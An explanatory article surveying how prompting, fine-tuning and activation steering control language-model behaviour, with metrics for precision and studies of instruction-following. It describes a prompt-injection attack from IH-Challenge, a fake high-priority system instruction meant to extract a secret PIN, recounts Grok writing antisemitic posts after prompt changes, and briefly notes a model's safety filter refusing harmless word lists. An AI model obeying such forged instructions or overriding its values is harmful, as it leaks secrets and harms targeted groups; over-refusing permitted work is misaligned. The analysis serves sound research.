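# Precise behavioural control of large language models: what prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering can and cannot do

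## What it means to control a model's behaviour precisely

Behavioural control means getting a large language model to show a target behaviour, such as adopting a trait or style, discussing a topic or following a rule. The control is precise if the model shows the target behaviour to the degree requested and its other behaviour doesn't change. For example, a publisher may want a news story rewritten for younger readers without changing the facts or tone, and a bank may want its support assistant to sound slightly warmer but otherwise behave as before.

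Developers have three established ways to control a model's behaviour. Prompting places text in the model's input. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its weights, the numbers that make up the network. Activation steering alters the intermediate values the model computes while it runs. Their differences follow from how the model turns a prompt into a reply.

### From prompt to reply

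A model splits text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and different models split it differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits the word "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). A model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (a small network inside the large one) processes each position on its own. Both parts add their result to the vector that came in:

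new vector = old vector + contribution of attention + contribution of the perceptron

Every layer reads from and adds to this running vector, which is called the token's residual stream. Its value at a particular layer is an activation. Through attention, a position can use information from earlier positions but not from later ones.

After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. A sampling rule picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the whole model runs again on the longer text, so a reply of three hundred tokens takes three hundred runs. Because each chosen token becomes part of the input for later runs, a small change early in a reply can affect the text through to the end, whether the effect is good or bad.

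The weights are the entries of the matrices that carry out all these steps. Modern models have between a billion and a trillion of them, according to *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026), which applies control theory to generative models. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. Activations last only as long as the computation that uses them, and they change with the prompt.

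### Where control can enter

*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software toolkit from IBM Research, sorts control methods by what they change and gives each a formula. In these formulas, p_θ(x) is the probability distribution over replies that a model with weights θ produces from a prompt x. Prompting replaces x with an edited prompt σ(x), which gives p_θ(σ(x)). Fine-tuning replaces θ with new weights θ′, which gives p_θ′(x). Activation steering keeps the prompt and weights the same and inserts a hook h, code that changes activations as the model runs, which gives p_θ^h(x).

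Suppose a developer wants more formal replies. With prompting, the developer adds a line such as "write formally" and the model processes it like any other text. With fine-tuning, the developer collects formal replies and trains on them until the weights favour that register, with or without an instruction. With activation steering, the developer picks a layer and adds a vector v to the residual stream there on every run, scaled by a number α:

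steered activation = activation + α · v

The vector v sets the direction of the change and α its strength. Set α to zero and the original model is back.

Miehling and colleagues include a fourth place to intervene, the rule that picks tokens from the probabilities. Developers can change that rule, for example to forbid certain words or to search several continuations for the best one. They can combine such changes with interventions at any of the other three places.

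All of these routes except the last work by changing activations. New weights compute different activations from the same prompt. Added instructions also change activations, because attention carries information from the instruction to every later position. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as a form of activation steering that the model performs on itself, in a way that is hard to interpret. On that view, the methods differ in who or what determines the change to the activations, and in how finely a person can adjust it.

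The methods also differ in timing. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe fine-tuning as the slowest loop in the system, because it happens before deployment, on whatever situations the developers thought to include. A correction to activations happens during the run and can depend on the current state, so it can be zero when the output is already within bounds. They conclude that changing the weights cannot by itself guarantee behaviour in contexts nobody listed in advance. This is a fair point about guarantees, but a fine-tuned model still responds to its context, because the new weights process whatever the prompt contains.

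### Cost, language and coherence

Developers compare control methods on three criteria. The first is how much data, computation and labour a method needs before it can produce a target behaviour. A prompt takes minutes to write. Fine-tuning requires examples and a training run, and may require both again for each new behaviour. Steering vectors take fewer resources to obtain than new weights, though most still require a set of examples.

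Natural-language controllability is the ability to set a new target by describing it in ordinary words. Prompting allows this, but ordinary steering vectors do not, because someone must first find a separate direction in the model for each target, such as "formal" or "cautious".

Coherence is whether the output is fluent, makes sense and still answers the request. An output can be fluent without answering the request, so *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 23 control methods, scores fluency and relevance to the instruction separately, each from 0 to 2. If the request was for a soup recipe, a well-written paragraph about bridges would score 2 for fluency and 0 for relevance.

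On these criteria alone, prompting looks hard to beat. It requires almost no resources, uses ordinary language, and usually produces text that reads well. But as Yang and colleagues point out, it lacks an explicit way to turn the behaviour up and down continuously. A writer can ask for "slightly" or "much" more formal text, but has no α to adjust. Whether that is a serious drawback depends on how much precision a developer needs.

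### Why getting the behaviour is not enough

Efficacy, meaning whether the target behaviour appears, is the obvious test of a control method, but a weak one. If a model refuses too many harmless requests, making it comply with every request, including harmful ones, would score perfectly on efficacy.

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) requires specificity as well as efficacy, where specificity means changing the target property and nothing else. It divides specificity into three kinds. General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and its performance on standard benchmarks. Control specificity means that properties closely related to the target stay the same. For example, a model changed to stop refusing harmless requests should still refuse dangerous ones. Robust specificity means that those related properties are also preserved on unusual inputs, including deliberate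 attacks. Control specificity is the easiest to overlook, because a model can lose a related property while its general benchmark scores stay the same.

Precise control means getting the degree of a behaviour right as well as avoiding side effects. Many replies satisfy "Be positive", but far fewer satisfy "Be mildly positive about the product and neutral about the delivery". *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that activation steering in particular degrades sharply as the specification becomes finer. A yes-or-no score for the behaviour would miss both errors of degree and side effects, so an evaluator has to measure how much the output changed and in what ways.

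### Precision as a distance

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) defines precise control for rewriting tasks, in which a user supplies a text and asks for certain changes. The paper places every text in a goal-space, whose axes are measurable attributes, each scaled from 0 to 1. It uses four axes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The original text (the source, s), the result the user wants (the target, t) and the text the model produces (the output, o) are each points in this space.

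The simplest measure of failure is the straight-line distance between what the user wanted and what the user got:

steering error = ‖t − o‖

This number does not distinguish between a model that went the right way and stopped short and one that wandered off sideways. So Chang and colleagues split the error into two parts. Let u be the direction of the requested change, that is, t − s divided by its own length. The part of the error that lies along u is a = (t − o) · u. The part at right angles to it is what remains, b = (t − o) − a·u. Then:

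miscalibration = |a| / ‖t − s‖

orthogonality = ‖b‖ / ‖o − s‖

Miscalibration is the overshoot or undershoot as a fraction of the requested change. Orthogonality measures side effects, as the share of the actual change that went in unrequested directions. The two measures have different denominators so that each error is scaled to the change it affects. The ideal value for all three measures is zero.

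A user has a text with reading difficulty 0.3 and formality 0.4, and asks a model to raise the difficulty to 0.7. The user does not mention formality, so the target is difficulty 0.7 and formality 0.4. The model returns a text with difficulty 0.6 and formality 0.6.

- The error t − o is (0.1, −0.2), and its length is √(0.01 + 0.04), so the steering error is 0.22.
- The request was a move of 0.4 along the difficulty axis. The output fell short by 0.1, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.
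- The text actually moved by (0.3, 0.2), a distance of 0.36. Of that, 0.2 was along the formality axis, so orthogonality is 0.2 / 0.36 = 0.55.

Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the change requested and the change delivered, which in this case is about 34 degrees. The useful part of the movement is 0.3 / 0.36 = 0.83 of its length, and the orthogonality is 0.55. The squares of these two numbers add up to one, but the numbers themselves do not, so calling either a "share" is slightly loose.

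Chang and colleagues measure reading difficulty with the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates the American school year a text suits from the length of its sentences and the number of syllables in its words. On their axis, 0 is grade 2.8 and 1 is grade 12.9. The user in the example started with a text for the end of fifth grade (5.8), asked for nearly tenth grade (9.9) and got 8.9. They measure formality with the Heylighen-Dewaele score, which rises with the proportion of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles (the formal group) and falls with that of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections (the informal group). The formality axis runs from 40.4 to 69.1. The text's score rose from 51.9 to 57.6 although the user hadn't asked for that change, which is equivalent to about six words in every hundred switching from the informal group to the formal one.

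Other outputs for the same request show why it takes more than one number to judge precision.

| Output (difficulty, formality) | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.6): close, but more formal | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| (0.5, 0.4): halfway, no side effect | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.6): right difficulty, more formal | 0.20 | 0 | 0.45 |
| (0.3, 0.4): source returned unchanged | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 |

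The second and third outputs have the same steering error but opposite faults. A user could fix the second by asking for more of the same change, while the third would need a different instruction and possibly a different method. The last row shows why side effects alone are not enough to judge control, since a model that does nothing has none.

Difficulty and formality often rise together in real prose, but a writer can raise formality while lowering difficulty. Shorter sentences lower the reading grade, and using nouns in place of pronouns raises formality. Models do not reliably do this. In one rewrite that Chang and colleagues examine, the model was asked to make a text more formal and easier to read. It replaced "i know x from high school" with a sentence that opens "The individual in question". Formality rose, but the average number of syllables per word also rose from 1.1 to 1.7, which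 alone adds about seven school grades.

Chang and colleagues compute an overall score by averaging the steering error over many sources and targets, spread as evenly as possible across the space. A test drawn from logs of real conversations would overrepresent common requests. People often ask for text that is longer and more formal, but seldom for text that is shorter and more formal, so a model could do well on logged requests by relying on the tendency of longer prose to be more formal.

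The definition covers only the attributes chosen as axes, and it depends on how well the formulas measure them. Slangy filler, for example, can raise the Flesch-Kincaid grade by making sentences longer, though few readers would call the result advanced. A model could also hit the target exactly with a text about something else, so Chang and colleagues separately check that each rewrite still concerns the same events as the original. Coherence is not one of the axes, so a method can look precise in goal-space even when its output is incoherent.

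Ordinary language also limits precision. The prompts in this test use "slightly" for changes below 0.2, "much" for changes above 0.5 and no modifier in between. The published scores sort requests and results into the same bands so that the model isn't penalised for vague wording, which means that changes of 0.3 and 0.4 count as the same. In the worked example, the prompt would have been just "make this harder to read", and neither a person nor a model could have inferred the figure 0.7 from that.

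### What control takes for granted

Goal-space measures how far an output is from its target, but not whether the target was attainable. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) argue that most work on controlling models takes three things for granted, and they use definitions from control theory to separate them.

**Reachability.** The reachable set contains every output value that some sequence of permitted interventions, such as user prompts, can produce from a given starting text after a given number of turns. No user, however skilled, can reach a target outside this set. The simplest example is a message already at the bottom of the formality scale, which no instruction can make less formal. Chang and colleagues avoid such cases by sampling only feasible targets. This is reasonable for comparing models, but it doesn't establish whether a particular target that someone has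 in mind is reachable.

Users may also be unable to get a target output from a model that is capable of producing it. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) asked people to get a model to reproduce outputs it had already generated. People did badly at finding prompts that would do this, with both image and language models.

Nobody can read the reachable set off the weights, so Cheng and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They divide the output scale into N bins, try m randomly drawn interventions and record which bins the outputs land in. To be confident at level 1 − δ of having seen every bin that such interventions hit with probability at least p, it is enough that

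m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

With ten bins and δ and p both at 0.05, that comes to 104 trials. The result requires no knowledge of the model's internals, but it depends on the interventions sampled. An empty bin means that prompts of this kind rarely or never lead to that bin, though better-designed prompts might.

**Controllability.** A target is controllable if it is reachable from every starting text. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with requests for sentences of a certain number of words, in conversations that begin with "Hi", "Hello", "Hey" or nothing at all. If a five-word sentence were reachable after the three greetings but not from the empty start, a developer who tested only on conversations with a greeting would report success, and the control would fail for every user who skipped the greeting. Because a single starting text can make a target uncontrollable under this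 strict definition, they also define a relaxed version, which keeps the values reachable from at least a fraction 1 − α of starting texts. (This α is a tolerance and is unrelated to steering strength.) With α at 0.25, the five-word sentence counts as controllable in this example. The developer has to decide whether failure from one starting text in four is acceptable.

**Calibration.** The output should track the value requested. In another of their examples, a user asks for a string of five characters and gets "A string", which has eight. When told of the mistake, the model offers "Cake", which has four, and then "Cakes", which has five. The model could produce five characters but did not do so when first asked. Chang and colleagues' miscalibration measures this error for a single request, while Cheng and colleagues' calibration covers the whole range of values that can be requested. They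 check whether the output rises whenever the request does, whether it rises in a straight line, and how large the average gap is between the request and the output.

Those checks can give different results. If requests for formality 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 yield 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the first two checks are perfect but the average gap is 0.3. A developer can correct for this by relabelling the scale, so that anyone who wants 0.7 asks for 0.4. Relabelling doesn't help when the model can't reach the target level. Being able to reach every level also doesn't guarantee that a model follows requests closely. In Cheng and colleagues' formality test, two small open models could both be brought to every level of the scale, but one tracked the requested levels more closely.

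A developer can try to control a model's behaviour precisely in four ways. The first is to instruct the model in words, which gives only coarse control over the strength of the behaviour. The second is to train the behaviour into the model's weights, which requires data and computation. The third is to intervene on the activations, which lets the developer set the strength numerically but requires a suitable direction and can make the text incoherent if the strength is too high. The fourth and most recent is to use a second network, called a hypernetwork, to turn a written description of the target behaviour into a steering vector or weight change. This lets the developer describe the behaviour in ordinary language and also adjust its strength.

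## Prompting: control by written instruction

Prompting can be used for a wider range of behaviours than the other control methods. A developer can immediately request any behaviour they can describe, and can reword the request if the result disappoints. They can also request new combinations of behaviours, such as a tax reminder written as a sea shanty.

Models learn to follow written instructions through earlier training. A model trained only to continue text may respond to "Summarise this letter" by writing another instruction. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks described in ordinary language, teaches it to carry out the request. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) traces the method to two early results. FLAN, a model with 137 billion weights tuned on more than 60 tasks, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tasks, all of kinds FLAN had not been trained on. People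 also preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights, to those of GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many. Prompting takes the user little effort because the model's developer has already done this training.

The same training helps keep the output coherent. A prompt is the kind of input the model learned from, so the activations it produces stay within the range that later layers can handle. In their main rewriting tests, Chang and colleagues discarded at most 6 of each model's 2,048 outputs for refusal, endless repetition or off-topic text.

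### How an instruction reaches the whole reply

An instruction stays in the input while the model writes, so every new token can draw on it. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel. For the current position, a head gives a relevance score to that position and every earlier one. It converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and uses them to mix information from those positions:

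contribution at position i = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wᵢvᵢ

Here vⱼ is a vector computed from the activation at position j, and wⱼ is its weight. If the first few positions hold "Write formally and avoid contractions", their vectors can affect both the first word of the reply and the three-hundredth. Nobody has to pick a layer, a direction or a strength, because the model learned during training how much weight to give such text.

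Instructions can lose influence in a long input, perhaps partly because the attention weights have a fixed total. Each weight is proportional to the exponential of its score. Suppose a head gives one instruction token a score of 5 and every other token a score of 0. With 100 other tokens, the instruction gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + 100), or about 60% of the weight. With 10,000 others, it gets about 1.5%. This dilution isn't inevitable, because real models have many heads and can learn to score instructions higher in long texts. There is some evidence for it in small models. Kutomanov describes an experiment in which Gong and Zhang trained small transformers on a memory task and found that attention became more spread out as the models had to remember further back.

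### What a request changes besides its target

Chang and colleagues' rewriting test measures how closely models follow a written request. The researchers paired each of 64 texts, drawn from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and television recaps, with 32 goals. Each goal changed three of four attributes (reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length) by 0.1 to 0.7 and kept the fourth the same. A template turned each goal into a prompt, such as a request to make the text longer, more formal and less varied in its language.

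Llama-3.3-70B, the largest open model in the test, had a median steering error of 0.452. Picking a random level for each attribute would have given 0.770, so the prompts clearly had an effect. But the model's median orthogonality was 0.718, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees between the requested change and the actual change. At that angle, a text changes slightly more at right angles to the requested direction than along it.

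Larger models mainly improved at judging the size of a change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 for the 70B version, while orthogonality barely fell. Chang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families.

Reading difficulty and formality were hard to separate. When a prompt asked Llama-3.3-70B for a text that was harder to read and left formality out, the result tended to be more formal as well. The formulas that measure the two attributes don't require this. The reading grade is

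0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

Joining pairs of ten-word sentences with "and" raises a text's reading grade by about four school years. It hardly changes formality, because conjunctions count neither for nor against it. But most difficult prose is academic, legal or official, and the model has probably learned from it to change difficulty and formality together. Its median error was 0.404 when the prompt asked for both to move in the same direction, and 0.535 when it asked for them to move in opposite directions.

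Chang and colleagues then tried to reduce the side effects by rewriting the prompts, using Llama-3.1-8B. Their default prompt told the model to change nothing else, even if the result sounded awkward. Other versions added specific editing advice, such as combining short sentences, or told the model to propose its edits before making them. Removing the instruction to change nothing else and adding editing advice cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. That instruction had reduced side effects somewhat, but it also made the model more conservative about the changes the user wanted. Orthogonality remained high with every version of the prompt.

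Best-of-N sampling, in which a program generates N replies and keeps the one closest to the target, worked better. With four attempts, Llama-3.1-8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than any model in the test reached with one attempt, including GPT-4.1 at 0.429. So even a small model can produce better rewrites than it usually does. But each doubling of N lowered the median error by at most 0.031, so even 128 attempts could not bring it below about 0.25. The method also requires a numerical target for scoring the attempts, which a request such as "slightly harder to read" doesn't provide.

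Chang and colleagues tested whether the model itself could learn to respond better to such prompts. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, which adjusts weights to earn a higher reward, and gave higher rewards for lower steering error. They simplified the task to two attributes, difficulty and formality, and each request changed only one of them. They trained on 384 texts with eight goals each and tested on 64 new texts with 16 goals each. The table gives mean scores, which are not comparable with the medians from the four-attribute test.

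| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Rewarded for low steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Rewarded for low miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Rewarded for low orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Before training, the model often changed the text too little. Its miscalibration was 0.986, close to the 1.00 for returning the text unchanged. It copied the source word for word in 135 of the 1,024 cases, which also kept its orthogonality low. Training on the full steering error made the model much better at matching the requested amount of change, but orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. Training on only one of these two components made the other worse.

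The researchers also tested the trained model on requests to change both attributes, which were not part of its training. Before training, mean orthogonality was 0.114 higher for requests in opposite directions than for requests in the same direction. Afterwards the gap was 0.005. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to control the attributes more independently, but their figures support a less favourable reading. The gap closed mostly because the model got worse at the easier, same-direction requests, for which orthogonality rose from 0.216 to 0.322. For opposite requests, it fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

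### Asking for a degree by number

A user who finds "slightly" too vague can give the model a number. Cheng and colleagues tested this with three small open models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. They asked each model for a story with a given formality between 0 and 1, and a separate neural network scored the result. If the score differed from the requested value, they used an automatic message to tell the model both values and whether its story was too formal or too informal. The conversation continued for up to five turns.

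Without examples, prompting could not get any of the three models to reach every level of formality, and all three tended to produce formal text. When the first prompt included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached every level by the fifth turn from at least 90% of the opening messages, and Qwen3-4B's median error was 0.09. SmolLM3-3B still could not reach every level.

For the two successful models, a single turn with five examples worked better than five turns of feedback without examples. One likely reason is that "formality 0.3" has no agreed meaning. Examples show what the scorer counts as 0.3, while a correction provides only one more point on the scale.

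Feedback also caused overshooting. When told that a story was too formal, a model often wrote one that was too informal, even though the message contained both numbers. *The Steerability of Generative Models* (Bentley, 2025) likewise found that people did not reliably get closer to a desired output by making more attempts.

Cheng and colleagues also compared Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, giving no examples in the prompt. Larger models could reach more of the scale, but most of the improvement in accuracy came by 4 billion weights. The 14B model had a mean error of about 0.25, compared with 0.33 for random output. A model that ignored the requested number and always wrote at 0.5 would also average 0.25. The larger Qwen models' output did correlate with the requested number, but it was not accurate enough for someone who needs a particular level. Results depended heavily on the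 task. Gemma3-4B tracked formality poorly but was almost perfectly calibrated when asked for an odd or even number or for a string of a certain length.

### How many instructions a prompt can hold

Deployed prompts usually contain many instructions. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. It reports that these instructions average 1,723 words and contain about 12 constraints each. According to Kutomanov, the best model tested followed every constraint in fewer than 30% of cases.

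In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the number of instructions by making each one a simple request to include a particular word. They asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 of these words. At 500, the best model included 68% of them. Models were more likely to follow instructions near the start of the list. Kutomanov notes that this bias peaked at 150 to 200 instructions and then faded, because with more instructions the errors spread over the whole list.

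Models released in 2026 do far better on this test. The software company Arize reran it in May 2026 and had to make it harder, because current models were including all 500 words. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half at 2,000. Some failures were new. Opus refused some lists because a safety filter reacted to combinations of words, and on the longest lists Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

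An instruction to include a particular word is unusually easy to follow, because the model has satisfied it once the word appears. Writing an exact number of sentences is harder, because the model must keep count until the end. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that GPT-4o included required keywords 98% of the time but produced the right number of sentences only 73% of the time, even when given no other instruction.

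In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models a mix of one to twelve constraints at a time, drawn from 36 kinds, and used programs to check every result. GPT-5.5, which can fit thousands of required words into a report, satisfied all the constraints in fewer than half of its replies once there were seven of them. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six constraints, Gemini 3.1 Pro at four, and the other twelve models at three or fewer.

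Multiplication explains much of this. If a model follows each instruction with probability p and its failures are independent, it follows all k of them with probability pᵏ. At 90% reliability, seven instructions give 0.9⁷, or 48%. To follow all seven 90% of the time, a model would have to follow each one 98.5% of the time. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.07 between pairs of constraints. Reliability on each constraint also fell as others were added. With eight constraints, the models satisfied 41% of them individually but satisfied all eight in only 5.7% of replies. (Multiplying 0.41 by itself eight times gives less than 0.1%. The observed figure is higher probably because it pools all the models, and the strongest ones account for many of the complete successes.)

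Telling the models to plan first did not help. They handled only one or two more constraints when they could check and revise their work, or when the best of five attempts was counted. Some of Vasileva's constraints, such as avoiding a letter of the alphabet, are closer to word puzzles than to business rules, so models may handle somewhat more constraints in ordinary prompts.

Models also fail to follow every rule in a long list when the rules are closer to those in a style guide. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules on things such as length, required and forbidden words, and the exact opening of the reply. With 80 rules, none of the models, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, produced a single fully compliant reply. Full compliance is a demanding standard, since even 99% reliability on each rule would give a perfect reply only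 45% of the time. One broken rule in 80 may be acceptable for a style guide, but if one of the rules prohibits disclosing customer data, the developer needs to know which rule the model will break.

Success rates can also be misleading when another language model does the checking. Kutomanov reports that in a test with ten simultaneous instructions, a model acting as judge rated 66% of answers fully compliant, while a program that checked the same requirements put the figure at 21%.

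### Whether instructions last

A system prompt, the text that a developer places before the user's first message, has to work for the whole conversation. *SEQUOR* (2026) tests this with simulated conversations and constraints taken from real ones. Compliance declined as the conversations grew longer. Kutomanov reports that over 50 turns it fell by more than 11% even with one constraint, by more than 38% with several at once, and by more than 40% when the user introduced them one after another. Replacing a constraint partway through restored compliance to its initial level, but compliance then declined faster than before.

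Part of the difficulty is finding instructions scattered through a long text. In MMMT-IF, an earlier test using conversations about images, models followed 81% of the instructions in force at the first turn and 64% at the twentieth. Repeating all the instructions at the end of the input raised compliance by 22 percentage points on average. Kutomanov also cites a 2026 experiment by Mittal in which repeating a formatting instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%. Developers can automate this repetition, so forgetting is easier to fix than side effects, but they have to know in advance which instructions to repeat. Repetition also doesn't settle what the model should do when two instructions conflict.

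### Which instruction takes priority

A bank's system prompt may forbid its assistant from discussing other customers, and a user may then ask about one. The model receives both texts as tokens in one input, with markers that show who wrote each part. Attention can draw on either text, and nothing in the basic architecture forces the model to follow the bank's instruction, so developers have to train it to give the system prompt priority over the user's message.

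*IH-Challenge* (2026) is a dataset for training frontier models to do this more reliably. One of its attacks is a fake system instruction, with a stated priority of 1,000, to write a summary that includes a secret PIN from the original system prompt. The attack imitates the form of an authoritative instruction and uses no technical exploit. It can work on a model that has learned to recognise authority from form.

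Placing a rule in the system prompt doesn't always make a model follow it more reliably, even when nothing contradicts it. Eliav gave models the same rules in either the system prompt or the user's message. With 160 rules, using the system prompt helped two of the five models, hurt two and didn't affect the fifth.

When instructions are incompatible, a model may also have its own order of preference. Vasileva gave models pairs of constraints that were impossible to satisfy together, such as avoiding the letter "e" and including the word "telephone". In these conflicts, models included the required word 73% of the time and never obeyed the letter ban. In other conflicts they favoured prohibitions over requirements, for example by leaving out all digits when another instruction called for numbers with a certain sum. These preferences held across all 15 models. If a developer writes two conflicting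 rules without ranking them, preferences acquired in training therefore determine which one the model follows.

### Small changes of wording

Two prompts that mean the same thing to a person can have different effects on a model. Kutomanov describes a test by Dong and colleagues, who wrote several close variants of each task and gave a model credit only if it succeeded on all of them. Compared with the usual scoring, results fell by 18.3% for GPT-5, the most consistent model, and by 61.8% for the least consistent.

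Some of that drop comes from random failure, not the wording. A model that succeeds 95% of the time on each of four variants, with failures at random, would succeed on all four only 81% of the time, a fall of 14%. GPT-5's result could therefore be mostly random failure, but random failure at this rate can't explain a fall of 62%.

Older models could also be very sensitive to layout. Eliav cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which changes to spacing, separators and capital letters moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In Eliav's test of rule-following, layout mattered much less. No model reliably did better with headings and bullet points, and one open model did better with plain text. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing them doesn't directly measure progress, but the results suggest that developers of current systems should worry more about a rule's content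 than its layout.

### Grok's system prompt

In July 2025, a few lines of instruction caused Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X, to write antisemitic messages, praise Hitler and at one point call itself "MechaHitler". According to the company's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a software update at about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7 added outdated instructions to Grok's input. They stayed for 16 hours, until xAI took the bot offline. The company blamed the update, not the underlying model, according to a transcript of its statement on the web page *Groks instructies*.

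xAI ran experiments on the added text to find out which lines were responsible, and identified three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and to reflect them in its response. The last said "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread.

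The instruction about tone would be harmless in many settings, such as customer service, where developers want an assistant to match the customer's formality. But Grok applied it to extremist posts, where matching the tone meant writing more extremism. The model followed the instruction too broadly, overriding other instructions and values that xAI expected to take priority.

xAI's explanation may be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the July 4 weekend the company had also changed Grok's public system prompt, adding an instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. That instruction is not among the three lines xAI blamed, and nobody outside the company has the experiments needed to separate the effects.

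xAI deleted the old instructions, retested the system on the posts that had triggered the failure, and published a new prompt. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that the new prompt told Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values" and to assume that the media and X are biased. xAI could make this fix quickly because it required no training. But the new instructions are also broad, and their effects depend on the post Grok is answering, so xAI still has to test them on many kinds of post.

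### Whether stronger models remove the limits

Defenders of prompting can point out that many of these failures come from small or old models. The newest models Chang and colleagues tested were GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and the small reasoning models of early 2025, and Cheng and colleagues' largest language model had 14 billion weights. If models keep getting better at following instructions, these failures may disappear without any work by the developer.

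The evidence suggests that newer models comply better with explicit rules. The best score for including 500 keywords rose from 68% to nearly 100% in about a year. In Vasileva's test, across all numbers of constraints, GPT-5.5 satisfied every constraint in 64% of replies, compared with 12% for Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from 2024. Laboratories have released stronger models since those tests, so the thresholds of seven mixed constraints and 5,000 keywords are probably out of date.

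The evidence is weaker for precise control. Arize, Vasileva and Eliav tested whether models followed rules. They did not measure whether a request only to make a text harder to read also made it more formal, or whether a request for formality 0.3 produced 0.3. In studies that measured these things, larger models came closer to the requested amount of change but had almost as many side effects as smaller ones. A model from late 2026 might do much better, but a high score for following rules doesn't establish that it would.

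Better instruction-following also can't make a vague instruction such as "slightly warmer" precise. A stronger model can make a better guess at the meaning, or ask, but a developer who needs the same degree of warmth in thousands of replies has to define it another way, for example with sample replies. The developer can include these samples in every prompt or train the model on them.

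## Fine-tuning: control by changing the weights

Fine-tuning lets a developer show a model what "slightly warmer" means, using example replies or a rule for scoring replies.

Examples and scores never fully specify the desired behaviour, though. A bank might train a model on a hundred warm replies from its best support agent, but those replies may also be long and offer refunds readily. The model could pick up all three habits, or it could be warm only about the topics in the examples.

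### How training changes the weights

Supervised fine-tuning starts from prompts paired with example replies. A program checks how probable the model finds each token of the example, given everything before it, and combines the results into a single number, the loss. Nguyen, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *Multi-Objective Linguistic Control of Large Language Models*, give the standard formula, which for one prompt x and one example reply y is

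L = − Σₖ log p_θ(yₖ | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

If the model gives the next token a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the loss, and at a probability of 0.5 it adds 0.69. The program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole dataset. The formula treats all tokens alike, so copying the agent's offer of a refund lowers the loss just as copying the warm greeting does.

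Preference training uses comparisons. People, or another model, choose the better of two replies to the same prompt. In direct preference optimisation, a method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, the loss for a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻ is

L = − log σ( β · [ log( p_θ(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( p_θ(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here p₀ is the model before training, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may move from p₀. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63 with β at 0.1. The loss depends only on how the two ratios compare, so it can fall even if the preferred reply becomes less likely, provided the rejected reply's probability falls by a larger factor.

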